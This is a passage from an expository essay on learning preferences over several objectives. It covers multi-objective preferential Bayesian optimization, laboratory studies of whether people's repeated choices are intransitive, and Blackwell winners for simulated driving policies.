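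DSTS also draws random weights from the same uniform distribution, but uses them only to choose the query. At each step it draws one set of weights θ and two independent samples from the posterior, each consisting of one function per objective. For each sample, it finds the design with the best Chebyshev score under θ, and these two designs form the query. When θ favors comfort, the query compares two designs that might be best for someone who cares mostly about comfort. New weights at the next query move the search to another part of the Pareto front, the set of objective scores that the Pareto-optimal designs achieve. The weights never affect the answers, so any inconsistencies in the data come only from ordinary errors.

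The output also differs accordingly, since DSTS aims to map the whole set of Pareto-optimal designs, and somebody still has to choose one of them. DSTS also needs a decision maker who can judge each objective separately. In the exoskeleton example, two people can each judge one objective, but someone comparing holiday photographs may be unable to say what her criteria are.

The consistency theorem for DSTS concerns a slightly modified version. Fix any reference design x_ref and a probability δ between 0 and 1. The algorithm chooses the first design of each query as before, but with probability δ it uses x_ref as the second. Suppose there are finitely many designs, two designs per query, and objectives drawn from the prior. Then, for every design x,

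P_n(x is Pareto-optimal) → 1 if x is Pareto-optimal, and 0 if it is not

where P_n is the posterior probability after the answers so far, and the convergence happens with probability one.

The proof compares designs through the reference design x_ref. If a design x keeps some posterior chance of being Pareto-optimal, it is the unique best design under some range of weights, so the algorithm keeps selecting it. Since a fixed share of queries use x_ref, x is compared with x_ref infinitely often, and the long-run frequency of the answers reveals the gap f_j(x) − f_j(x_ref) on every objective j. The same is true of any other design x′ that keeps such a chance. The difference between the two gaps shows whether x′ is better than x on every objective, and therefore whether x can be Pareto-optimal.

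Without the reference design, two designs that are best under quite different weights might rarely appear in the same query, because both designs in a query share the same θ. With one objective this problem doesn't arise, so Astudillo and colleagues need no reference design. In three test problems they used a random reference design in about 5% of queries (δ = 0.05), and the results barely changed.

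The subtraction in the proof relies on log-odds adding up across comparisons. They add up within each objective but not when answers given under changing weights are pooled, so comparing every design with a reference would not fix PBO-DTS-IF. In the DTLZ2 example, the gap between the designs at 20° and 45° depends on whether the learner measures it directly or through the design at 25°.

Separate answers don't guarantee success either. Astudillo and colleagues prove that qEHVI, an established multi-objective rule they adapted to preference data, can fail even with unlimited answers. In their counterexample, qEHVI keeps selecting the same two designs to compare forever, and the probability that a third design is the best never changes.

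### The six test problems

A simulated decision maker answers every query in all six problems. Four of the problems use standard mathematical test functions, two of which imitate measures of car crash safety. The fifth tunes the controller of a simulated car that follows another vehicle towards a goal, switching between pursuing the goal and avoiding a collision. Its four objectives are lane keeping, speed tracking, heading angle and collision avoidance. The sixth tunes five features of an exoskeleton's gait, such as step length and foot clearance. "Comfort" in this problem is a formula that combines walking speed, peak pelvis acceleration and a tracking error.

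Each run began with 2(d + 1) random queries, where d is the number of design variables, and each algorithm then chose 100 more. Astudillo and colleagues repeated every run 30 times with different starting data. They set the noise on each objective so that the decision maker errs 20% of the time when comparing designs from the top 1% on that objective. For comparison, they also ran random queries and three multi-objective rules designed for observable scores, qEHVI, qParEGO and qMES. Like DSTS, qParEGO uses random Chebyshev weights, while qMES picks the queries expected to be most informative. All three rules received a separate answer for each objective, as DSTS did, and used the same Gaussian processes, so they differ from DSTS only in how they choose queries.

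| Problem | Design variables | Objectives | Answers DSTS received in 100 queries | Best hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ1 | 6 | 2 | 200 | DSTS |
| DTLZ2 | 3 | 2 | 200 | DSTS and qParEGO |
| Vehicle Safety | 5 | 3 | 300 | qMES, then DSTS |
| Car Side Impact | 7 | 4 | 400 | DSTS, with qMES close |
| Autonomous Driving | 4 | 4 | 400 | DSTS |
| Exoskeleton | 5 | 2 | 100, plus energy measurements | DSTS, with qParEGO and qMES close |

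*Hypervolume* measures how well a set of designs covers the Pareto front. It is calculated from a reference point that is poor on every objective. Each design defines a box, with one corner at the reference point and the opposite corner at the design's scores. The hypervolume is the total volume these boxes cover, with overlaps counted once, so a design adds to it only if its box covers volume that the others don't. In this experiment, the hypervolume included every design the decision maker had seen, including those in the random opening queries.

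On DTLZ2, with the reference point at (−1.5, −1.5), the whole front covers an area of 1.46. The balanced design at 45° covers 0.63 by itself, either end of the arc covers 0.75, and the two ends together cover 1.25. These areas depend on the reference point. At (−1.1, −1.1), the balanced design covers 0.15 and either end covers 0.11, but the two ends together still cover more than the balanced design, at 0.21.

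PBO-DTS-IF finished below DSTS on every problem. On DTLZ2 it also finished below random search, as did qEHVI and qMES. Astudillo and colleagues attribute random search's good result to the small number of design variables, and note that it showed the decision maker many poor designs. In their plots of the queried designs, those from PBO-DTS-IF and qMES cluster where one objective reaches its maximum, while those from DSTS and qParEGO spread along the arc. PBO-DTS-IF was the fastest method, with average runtimes of 6 to 8 seconds against 13 to 36 for DSTS, because it fits one Gaussian process instead of several.

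### How much of the gap comes from switching?

Astudillo and colleagues conclude that a single-objective approach is "insufficient to explore the optimal trade-offs" when objectives conflict. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show how much harm the changing weights did, because the number of answers DSTS received and the use of hypervolume as the measure could also have produced much of the gap.

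With four objectives, DSTS received four answers for every one that PBO-DTS-IF received, because the comparison counts queries rather than answers. Its answers were also far more reliable. On DTLZ2, the 20% rule gives a noise scale of about 0.003, while the designs at 20° and 45° differ by 0.23 on the first objective, so DSTS would almost never receive a wrong answer about that pair. PBO-DTS-IF's answers would split 57–43. Distinguishing this from an even split with 80% power at the 5% level would take about 390 answers on that pair alone, but its whole budget on DTLZ2 was 108. The changing weights explain why its answers are unreliable, but not why it received fewer of them.

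Hypervolume also favors methods designed to cover the front. A single-utility method looks for one best design and, if it works, spends most of its later queries near it. On DTLZ2, a perfect search for the balanced design would score 0.63 out of a possible 1.46, plus whatever its earlier queries covered. Random search keeps covering new regions for all 108 queries, so it has an advantage on this measure whether or not the decision maker's weights change.

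The experiment has no decision maker with fixed weights, so it does not show how much of the gap would remain without switching. Such a decision maker would give one answer per query with the same noise, and the learner would fit one utility as before. If PBO-DTS then covered the front just as poorly, switching could not explain the low hypervolume. It probably would, since a search that succeeds under fixed weights ends at a single design. One extra run per problem would be enough, because the answers DSTS receives do not depend on the weights. A fairer measure for both kinds of decision maker would be how good the final recommendation is under her average weights.

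The pull towards extreme designs is harder to explain. Majority cycles cannot explain it on DTLZ2, which has only two objectives. Apart from the effects of noise, the majority relation there follows the ranking at the median weight of one half, which puts the balanced design first. The decision maker prefers the balanced design to either end of the arc 59% of the time. Against rivals spread evenly along the arc, the balanced design wins 56% of the time and an end only 36%. A logistic utility fitted to evenly spread comparisons would therefore peak in the middle, so the answers, taken at face value, should have drawn the search away from the extremes.

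Noise at a scale of 0.003 is too small to reverse these figures. The ρ term slightly favors the ends, but with ρ at 0.05 an end wins a majority only against designs within about five degrees of it. qMES also went to the extremes, although it received separate answers that involved no weights. Astudillo and colleagues suspect that qMES overvalues queries about very different designs because it chooses queries as if they would return the designs' scores. They offer no explanation for PBO-DTS-IF.

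The shape of the problem may be responsible. Both ends of the arc lie at the edge of the design space, where x_1 is 0 or 1, and the balanced design lies at its center. A Gaussian process is usually least certain at the edges, where it has data on only one side, and functions drawn from an uncertain posterior often peak there. Pooled answers close to 50–50 would leave PBO-DTS-IF uncertain for a long time, so its random draws would keep sending it to the edges. The fixed-weight run would test this conjecture. A decision maker who always weighs the two objectives equally gives much more decisive answers about distant designs, so the search should leave the edges sooner.

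Vehicle Safety, Car Side Impact and Autonomous Driving have three or four objectives, so their simulated answers could contain cycles. Astudillo and colleagues do not report whether they did. We cannot tell from the lower hypervolume, because it is also lower in problems where the noise-free majority has a clear order.

### Later work on changing preferences

Most later work on preferential Bayesian optimization still assumes one utility. As late as April 2026, *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty*, a paper with an application to vehicle design, describes multi-objective methods as generally assuming that preferences are known in advance and fixed.

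A single utility may still be enough, but only if the learner has a record of what causes the weights to change. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives the utility a second input, the context z, so that it scores a pair (θ, z), where θ here stands for the climate control settings. Similarly, an agent who knew about the stalled train could fit one utility to the flat hunter's answers by scoring each flat together with how her day had gone. Her Monday and Thursday answers would then concern different pairs and would not conflict.

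Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026), in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, deal with causes that nobody records. They assume that the decision maker switches among a few "archetypes", each with its own fixed weights, such as one that puts cost first and another that puts safety first. The chance of preferring outcome y to y′ is then an average over the archetypes:

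P(y over y′) = Σ_k η_k Φ((U_k(y) − U_k(y′)) / (√2 σ))

Here η_k is the share of queries that archetype k answers, U_k is its utility, σ is the size of the noise, and Φ is the Gaussian counterpart of the logistic curve. The learner estimates the weights and the shares together. The number of archetypes need not be set beforehand, because the prior shrinks the shares of unneeded archetypes. The learner can choose queries that the archetypes would answer differently, queries that refine one archetype's weights, or a blend of the two.

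This setting removes two of the problems with the earlier comparison. Every method receives one answer per preference query, and the measure is the gap in the archetypes' average utility between the best design found so far and the best possible design. But the task is easier in another respect, because the learner has every design's scores on the objectives and only the weights are hidden.

Dubey and colleagues tested the method on two standard functions, using versions of DTLZ2 with six objectives and WFG9 with eight. They also used 10,000 simulated designs for a plastics process, where three archetypes represented economic, environmental and health priorities with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. In this problem, the simulation kept the current archetype with probability 0.8 after each query and otherwise drew again, possibly getting the same one. The economic archetype therefore lasted about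 eight queries at a time on average. The formula above treats each query as an independent draw, so it doesn't account for these streaks.

When the decision maker had several archetypes, the mixture reached better designs than methods that fit a single set of weights. In one comparison the remaining shortfall was 0.282 for the mixture and 0.697 for a single-utility method. Dubey and colleagues also ran a control that the earlier experiment lacks, a decision maker with only one archetype. There the single-utility method did best and the mixture came close. This reversal is better evidence than the hypervolume results that switching itself does damage, because the two conditions differ only in how the decision maker produces answers.

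The evidence is still thin. The main text reports five runs per method and the supplement reports three. The formula for the archetypes' utility is also inconsistent. The first definition rates a design by its best weighted objective, but the proof uses its worst, which is correct for a Chebyshev formula. The archetypes are simulated, and Dubey and colleagues name tests with human decision makers as an important next step.

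## Repeated choices in the laboratory: do people switch rankings?

Astudillo and colleagues programmed their simulated decision maker to draw new weights at every query. Psychologists have tested whether real people do anything similar, mostly by asking them to choose between the same few gambles many times. Most people's choice frequencies are compatible with a ranking that changes between queries, but they are usually just as compatible with a stable ranking and some errors. The clearest cycles seem to come instead from a fixed rule that uses different criteria for different pairs.

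### One answer per pair

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory cannot describe people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately. In one of the earliest experiments, he asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first was the most intelligent, second in wealth and last in looks. The second was the best-looking, second in intelligence and last in wealth. The third was the richest, second in looks and last in intelligence. These ranks follow the same pattern as those of the three walking aids.

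The students' majority choices formed a cycle. They chose the most intelligent partner over the best-looking by 39 votes to 23, the best-looking over the richest by 57 to 5, and the richest over the most intelligent by 33 to 29. Seventeen students gave cyclic answers individually. May attributed their answers to a rule of choosing whichever partner was ahead on two of the three criteria. This rule produces a cycle even when the student's preferences stay the same.

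The 17 cyclic students all had the same cycle as the majority, and without them the group had no cycle. By majority vote, the other 45 ranked the best-looking partner first (by 23 votes to 22), the most intelligent second and the richest last. But these counts don't show that anyone used the two-out-of-three rule. If every student had answered each question independently, with the group's frequencies as probabilities, 0.63 × 0.92 × 0.53, or 31%, would have given cyclic answers in that direction by chance. That is 19 students, slightly more than May found. Distinguishing a rule from changing answers requires asking the same person about each pair several times.

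### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, collected such answers. He wanted to find out whether he could produce reliable cycles, and he makes clear that he was not measuring how common they are. He used five gambles, each of which paid nothing if it lost:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
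| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the payoff in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore such small differences and take the higher payoff when two gambles were adjacent in the list, but to go by the chance of winning when the gambles were far apart. This rule, called a *lexicographic semiorder*, would lead them to choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a. An employer follows the same kind of rule if she hires the candidate with the higher IQ score unless the two scores are within three points of each other, in which case she hires the more experienced one.

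Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose answers showed signs of the pattern. They returned once a week for five weeks. In each session they chose from each of the ten pairs four times, with irrelevant gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. This produced 20 answers per pair from each person. Tversky counted six of the eight as having majority cycles, always in the direction he had predicted. The seventh participant's answers also form a weak cycle, but in the opposite direction.

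Here is how often the first participant chose the gamble with the higher payoff:

| Distance in the list | Pairs | Chose the higher payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | a–b, b–c, c–d, d–e | 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% |
| 2 steps | a–c, b–d, c–e | 70%, 65%, 60% |
| 3 steps | a–d, b–e | 45%, 40% |
| 4 steps | a–e | 15% |

If she ranks the gambles by a weighted sum of payoff and chance of winning, switching between different weights cannot produce these figures. Each step down the list lowers the payoff by 25 cents and adds one chance in 24 of winning. So for any given weights, either every step is an improvement or none is, and her ranking must be abcde or the reverse. However often she switches between these two rankings, she should choose the higher payoff equally often in all ten pairs, but the frequency with which she chooses it falls from about 80% to 15% across the pairs.

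A more flexible formula has the same problem. Suppose she multiplies the chance of winning by the payoff raised to some power, and the power changes from query to query as she feels more or less drawn to big prizes. She would still have to choose a over e between 75% and 85% of the time, the lowest and highest of her frequencies for neighboring gambles. Tversky selected his participants using separate answers from the preliminary session, so the selection doesn't explain the gap.

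In an interview with Tversky, one participant described the rule almost exactly. He said he took the higher payoff when the difference between two gambles was small and the higher probability when it was big. When asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so.

The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave a single session to 36 other undergraduates, and 13 of them met his selection criterion with the original gambles. Only 6 did when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning, and 8 did when he reduced the differences in payoff.

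A second experiment replaced gambles with college applicants, described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told another 36 students that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He used each student's choices among ten applicants to estimate how large a difference in ability had to be before the student acted on it. He then gave the 15 students who fitted the pattern a new set of five applicants, based on their own thresholds. Of all the triples of answers, 30.7% were cyclic, compared with 30.2% predicted by the small-differences rule and 19.9% predicted by the best-fitting probabilities with a majority order. None of the students realized that their choices were intransitive, and a few asked to see the records.

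Tversky also showed that cycles can occur even when a person considers every criterion and never changes their mind. Suppose a person compares two options by taking the difference on each criterion, transforming it with a fixed curve, and adding up the results. If all the curves are straight lines, this is a weighted sum. Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, straight lines are the only curves that rule out cycles. In the walking aids example, design A leads B by 1 on comfort and 1 on speed, and trails by 2 on battery life, so at equal weights they tie. If the person is less sensitive to large differences and takes square roots, A gets 1 + 1 − 1.41 = 0.59 and wins. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A. May's two-out-of-three rule is an extreme case, in which every lead counts the same whatever its size.

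A person whose weights change between queries can give cyclic answers, and her answer to the same pair varies. A person who weighs criteria differently for different pairs can also give cyclic answers, even if she answers each pair the same way every time.

### Picking a criterion at random

In 1972 Tversky proposed a model of the first kind, called *elimination by aspects*. It treats each option as a set of desirable features, or aspects. A decision maker picks an aspect, eliminates every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. The online summary *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveler who rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then narrows the choice by distance from the beach and looks at guest reviews last. That traveler takes the criteria in order of importance, whereas in Tversky's model she would pick each aspect at random, with a probability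 proportional to its weight.

The flat hunter gives low rent a weight of 5, a short commute 3 and a balcony 2. Mill Lane has low rent and a balcony, while Station Road has a short commute and a balcony. If she thinks of the balcony first, it eliminates neither flat, so she picks another aspect. Her choice depends on whether she thinks of rent or the commute first, so she takes Mill Lane with probability 5/(5 + 3) = 62.5%. The next time she answers, she may start with a different aspect and choose the other flat.

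Her answers vary from query to query, but with two options at a time, her majority choices never form a cycle. She chooses one flat over another more than half the time if its unshared aspects weigh more than the other's. Adding the shared aspects to both flats doesn't change which is heavier, so her majority choices follow the flats' total weights. Each flat has a single total, and ordering flats by that number can't produce a cycle. Mill Lane's total is 7 and Station Road's is 5, so she chooses Mill Lane over Station Road more than half the time.

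A logistic utility still doesn't fit, for the same reason as with X+, X and Y. A third flat that is cheap but has no balcony ties with Station Road, at 5/(5 + 5) = 50%, yet Mill Lane beats the third flat every time and Station Road only 62.5% of the time.

Random switching between criteria therefore doesn't guarantee cycles, even with three criteria. If the clinic picked one criterion at random and chose the walking aid that scored higher on it, A would beat B two thirds of the time, since A leads on comfort and speed. In elimination by aspects, a lead of two points counts as two aspects ("scores at least 2" and "scores at least 3"). B's big lead on battery life then offsets A's two small leads, and with the same weights for each criterion, A and B are each chosen half the time. Elimination by aspects also can't explain the choices of Tversky's first participant, because her majority choices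 form a cycle.

### Mixtures of rankings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that Tversky's majority cycles don't prove that people have cyclic preferences, although many researchers took them as proof. They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two of three places: the alumni center, the library or the coffee shop. Over many meetings she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place closer to where she is teaching, which is near the alumni center on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. As with the clinic, every answer comes from a complete ranking, and the cycle appears only when the student adds up answers from different days.

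Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether a person's choice frequencies could come from some mixture of rankings. For five gambles, this means checking the triangle condition on every triple, which gives 20 inequalities.

A person who draws rankings at random can still break an inequality by chance in a finite sample. The usual chi-square thresholds are also wrong when the best-fitting probabilities lie on the edge of what the inequalities allow. Tversky used those thresholds to reject a majority order for five of his eight participants. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that when Iverson and Falmagne corrected the calculation in 1985, only one violation was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues used Davis-Stober's 2009 method to find the right thresholds for the triangle inequalities, and applied it to Tversky's data and to a new experiment.

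Eighteen undergraduates at the University of Illinois, recruited without screening, took part in the new experiment. They chose between pairs of gambles from three sets: Tversky's gambles with payoffs converted to 2007 dollars, five cash gambles with equal expected values, and five gambles for prizes such as sandwiches or movie rentals. They saw every pair within each set 20 times in a single session of 818 choices, then played one of their chosen gambles for real.

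| Data | People | Frequencies broke the triangle condition | Broke it significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's participants | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Illinois, Tversky's gambles | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Illinois, equal expected values | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| Illinois, prizes | 18 | 6 | 0 |

Both significant violations in Illinois came from the same student. According to the results table, 36 of the 54 Illinois data sets satisfy every inequality, although the article gives the number as 23 in the text. Either way, 52 of the 54 are statistically compatible with a mixture of rankings. Two rejections are fewer than the 5% expected by chance if everyone were drawing rankings at random.

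These results are good evidence against strong and common cycles, but much weaker evidence that people switch rankings. A person with one fixed utility and logistic errors also satisfies the triangle condition. So does a person who tosses a coin every time, since the three choice probabilities in each triple then add up to 1.5.

A real student's choices can resemble coin tosses. Regenwetter and colleagues grouped each student's first answers to the ten pairs into one round, the second answers into another, and so on, and counted the cyclic triples in the 20 rounds. Someone tossing a coin would produce 50 cyclic triples out of 200 on average. One student had 49 for the gambles with equal expected values and still satisfied every inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues rightly take such cases to show that counting cycles is misleading, but a student so close to indifference can't tell us much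 about whether people switch rankings.

The test also has trouble detecting moderate cycles. Tversky's first participant came closest to a cycle on a, d and e. She chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% of the time, and e over a 85% of the time, so the proportions sum to 2.15. A mixture of rankings allows a sum of at most 2, but with 20 answers per pair the standard error of the sum is about 0.16, and her p-value is 0.34. The test rejects the mixture only for Tversky's third participant, who chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time, and e over a 75% of the time, for a sum of 2.35. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that the test detects 77% of violations on average, but they drew those violations at random from all possible choice probabilities, and many would be more extreme than any real person's choices.

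A mixture of rankings may fit the data and still be strange. The choice frequencies of Tversky's first participant are close to those of someone who draws one of the rankings abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd, each a fifth of the time. Such a person would choose the higher payoff 80% of the time for neighboring gambles, 60% for gambles two steps apart, 40% at three steps and 20% at four. Nine of the participant's ten frequencies are within five percentage points of these. But the ranking deabc puts gamble d first and gamble c last, although they are neighbors in both payoff and chance of winning. It is hard to think of a trade-off between the two criteria that would produce this ranking. The small-differences rule explains the same frequencies more naturally, if the participant applies it with some errors or with a threshold that varies.

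A majority cycle weak enough to satisfy the triangle condition, like the adviser's, is more telling, because a random mixture could produce it and a fixed utility with independent errors could not. Among Tversky's eight participants, only the seventh has one. This person chose b over a 55% of the time, a over d 60% and d over b 60%, which adds up to 1.75. But with 20 answers per pair, that is 11, 12 and 12 answers, which someone with no preference could easily give. Tversky's test did not come close to rejecting a majority order for this participant.

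### How long does a preference last?

The adviser changes her ranking between days, while the simulated decision maker in the previous section changes hers between queries. If the student had asked his adviser all three questions on a Monday, her answers would have been consistent. The statistical test in *Transitivity of Preferences* treats every answer as an independent draw, so it models someone whose ranking can change between any two queries.

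Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects that this independence is doubtful. People may keep the same preferences for a while, so their answer to one query helps to predict their answer to the next. He agrees that the evidence against transitivity is weak, but he argues that overall frequencies cannot settle the matter, because very different patterns of answers can produce the same frequencies. His examples can be adapted to the adviser's case. Suppose three people each answer the three queries once in every block of trials, and each chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time. Here is what 27 blocks would look like on average:

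| Answers in a block | New ranking each block | New ranking each query | Always cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking ABC, BCA or CAB | 27 | 12 | 0 |
| Ranking ACB, BAC or CBA | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| The reverse cycle | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The first person never gives a cyclic set of answers, the second gives one in a third of the blocks, and the third gives one in every block. All three have the same choice frequencies, which satisfy the triangle condition. To tell the three people apart, a researcher needs a record of the answers in each block, but Birnbaum notes that nobody preserved Tversky's data in a form that allows this.

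Birnbaum prefers what he calls the *true-and-error model*. Each person has one set of true preferences throughout a block, which may or may not be cyclic, and makes independent slips in reporting them. The true preferences can change between blocks. To measure the slips, the researcher asks the same query twice within a block, separated by other queries. If p is the probability that the person truly prefers gamble S to gamble R in a given block, and e is the chance of a slip, then

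P(chooses S both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(gives two different answers) = 2e(1 − e)

The second formula doesn't contain p, so disagreement within a block depends only on the rate of slips. With e = 0.1, the two answers differ 18% of the time. If the person's true preference is equally likely to be S or R in each block, answers from different blocks differ 50% of the time, and the extra disagreement is due to lasting changes of preference. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) used this approach to look for the cycles that Tversky's rule predicts.

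Birnbaum illustrates the difference with invented data from 200 blocks. The overall frequencies satisfy the triangle condition, but 71 of the blocks contain the same cycle. If the answers were independent, about 55 blocks would contain it, and a model that assumes independence fits the full set of patterns badly. The true-and-error model fits almost perfectly if the person has cyclic preferences in 66% of the blocks and the ranking ACB in the rest, with errors in about a fifth of the answers.

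But the true-and-error model also assumes something about how long preferences last, and it can mislead when that assumption fails. The person in the table who draws a new ranking for each query gives different answers to the same query 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 44% of the time, whether or not the two queries are in the same block. The model can reproduce this only by giving her one permanent cyclic preference and a slip rate of one third. It would therefore classify her preferences as cyclic, although every answer came from a proper ranking. The triangle condition makes the opposite mistake by passing the always-cyclic person.

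Whether answers are independent is therefore crucial. Birnbaum concluded that the available data fit independent slips better than independent choices, and he later published two new tests that appeared to show dependence in the Illinois data. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, responded with simulations in which the tests' false-alarm rates were unknown and varied with the true choice probabilities. They also objected that Birnbaum had analyzed only one of the three sets of gambles, and found that his results did not replicate for the same students on the other two.

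Cha and colleagues instead applied an older test, which counts how often a student's answer to a pair changes from one presentation to the next. If the answers are independent and the student chooses one gamble with probability θ, the expected number of changes over 20 presentations is 38θ(1 − θ), or 9.5 for a student who is evenly split. A student whose preferences lasted a long time would change answers less often. About 3% of the 540 tests, one for each student and pair, rejected independence, which is below the 5% expected by chance.

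They also point out that independence is an assumption of the significance test, not of the triangle condition itself. The condition holds for average frequencies even if the mixture of rankings drifts over time, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. This protects people with real rankings from being wrongly rejected on average, but it doesn't help identify people with cyclic preferences who pass anyway.

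The 540 tests show that the Illinois students did not generally hold one preference for a large part of the session and another for the rest, but they cannot show that preferences changed at every query. For an evenly split student, the number of changes would have to fall from 9.5 to 5 or fewer before a single test flagged it as too low. Repeats of a pair were also at least 24 trials apart, so the tests could not detect a preference that lasted for ten trials. Such a preference would appear only as a connection between answers to different pairs shown close together, and each test covers only one pair.

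The exchange also does not compare a single session with several. Tversky spread his queries over five weeks, while the Illinois students answered theirs in one sitting, so his participants had more opportunity for lasting changes in preference. If a decision maker kept her weights steady for an hour but had different ones a week later, the Illinois data could not show the change.

Later studies have not settled the question. Birnbaum (2010) reported that few people's choices between gambles fit any lexicographic semiorder, which suggests that Tversky's rule describes a minority. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's gambles and found that many individuals had majority cycles of the predicted kind. A simplified version of Tversky's model of transformed differences fitted most people's data very well. *Intransitive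 preferences or choice errors*, a reply to a 2020 reanalysis by Birnbaum, accepts the true-and-error model as a coherent alternative but notes that not everyone considers it uniquely suited to testing transitivity.

Queries in which one gamble is better on one criterion and at least as good on the other could separate switching from slips. A person who switches weights always chooses the better gamble, as long as both criteria keep some weight, while a person who makes random slips sometimes chooses the worse one. Some of the irrelevant gambles in the Illinois experiment formed pairs of this kind. The 36 trials that Cha and colleagues print for one student include two cash pairs with equal payoffs and different chances of winning, and the student chose the better chance both times. The student also chose b over d on trial 1, c over b on trial 13, and d over c on trial 21. These choices form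 a cycle, but a single change of weights is enough to explain it, because the student chose the higher payoff on trial 1 and the better chance of winning on the other two.

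## Driving policies judged one criterion at a time

If changing weights make someone's overall choices inconsistent, one remedy is to ask about each criterion separately and weigh the criteria afterwards. A person can say which of two cars is quicker without deciding how much speed matters. DSTS does this but produces a whole set of Pareto-optimal designs. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) wanted a single recommendation, and they tested their method on people who watched simulated self-driving cars. The policy they recommended beat the policy people had favored overall by 27 votes to 14, but a second recommendation, for a different trade-off, lost. The data also contradict an assumption behind both recommendations.

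### Target sets and the Blackwell winner

The method starts from a table that gives, for each pair of options and each criterion, the share of people who prefer one to the other. Suppose policy A drives smoothly and policy B drives fast, and 80% of people find A more comfortable while 90% find B quicker. On comfort and speed, A scores (0.8, 0.1) against B, and B scores (0.2, 0.9) against A. Any policy scores (0.5, 0.5) against itself.

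A car can also mix the two, driving like A with probability t and like B otherwise. Bhatia and colleagues assume that a mixture's score on each criterion is the average of its parts' scores. An even mixture then scores (0.35, 0.70) against A and (0.65, 0.30) against B.

They don't make this assumption about overall preferences. In their illustration, 60% of people prefer A to B overall, yet a majority prefers an even mixture of the two to either one. Averaging would give the mixture only 45% against A, because half of it is A, which ties at 50%, and half is B, which gets 40%. But passengers who want a ride that is acceptable on both criteria may well like the mixture best.

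Someone then has to specify the *target set*, which contains every acceptable combination of scores, for example all those with at least 0.4 on both comfort and speed. The *Blackwell winner* is the mixture whose scores come closest to the target set against its worst opponent. It is named after David Blackwell, who in 1956 studied games whose payoffs are lists of numbers.

In the example, only two scores can fall below 0.4. One is the mixture's comfort score against A, which is 0.2 + 0.3t, and the other is its speed score against B, which is 0.5 − 0.4t. Driving more like A raises the first and lowers the second. If distance means the largest shortfall on any criterion, the best mixture makes the two shortfalls equal:

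0.4 − (0.2 + 0.3t) = 0.4 − (0.5 − 0.4t)

This gives t = 3/7. The car drives like A 43% of the time and misses the target by 0.07, while A alone would miss it by 0.3 and B alone by 0.2.

Bhatia and colleagues also give a target that requires at least 0.3 on each criterion and a total of at least 0.9. Every mixture with t between 1/3 and 1/2 meets it, so a Blackwell winner need not be unique.

Fixed weights can't single out a compromise here. If comfort gets weight w, A's average score against B is 0.1 + 0.7w. A wins when w is above 4/7, B wins when it is below, and at exactly 4/7 all mixtures tie. Weighted sums couldn't single out the compromise flat on Park Street for the same reason. Bhatia and colleagues prove that every set of weights corresponds to some target set, but that some Blackwell winners can't be obtained with any weights.

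With a single criterion, nobody needs to choose a target, because some mixture of policies always gets at least 0.5 against every opponent. With two criteria, there may be no mixture that gets at least 0.5 on both against every opponent, even though a car can get (0.5, 0.5) against any one opponent by copying it.

### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues built five policies for a driving simulator:

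| Policy | Behavior |
|---|---|
| A | Keeps to the right-hand lane and drives slowly |
| B | Prefers the left-hand lane and drives as fast as possible |
| C | Drives conservatively and avoids collisions |
| D | Moves towards other cars and obstacles |
| E | Prefers the center lane and gets ahead of other cars |

Fifty people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk watched the policies on an empty road, among cones and in traffic. For each of the ten pairs, they said which car was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide. They also said which one they would choose for their own journey. (The published shares are all multiples of 1/44, so they seem to come from 44 of the 50.)

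On this overall question, C beat every other policy. It also won under all nine sets of weights Bhatia and colleagues tried on the five criteria, including the nearly equal weights the participants reported.

No fixed weighted average of the criterion shares reproduces the overall shares. Most people judged A better than B on every criterion except quickness, but 61% chose B overall. An average can match that result only if quickness gets at least 36% of the weight. Yet 70% chose C over B, although 89% found B quicker, which rules out any weight on quickness. Chance may explain part of the discrepancy. The discrepancy also doesn't prove that people changed their weights, because the shares measure how many people saw a difference, not how large it was. Perhaps A was much slower than B, and C only slightly slower.

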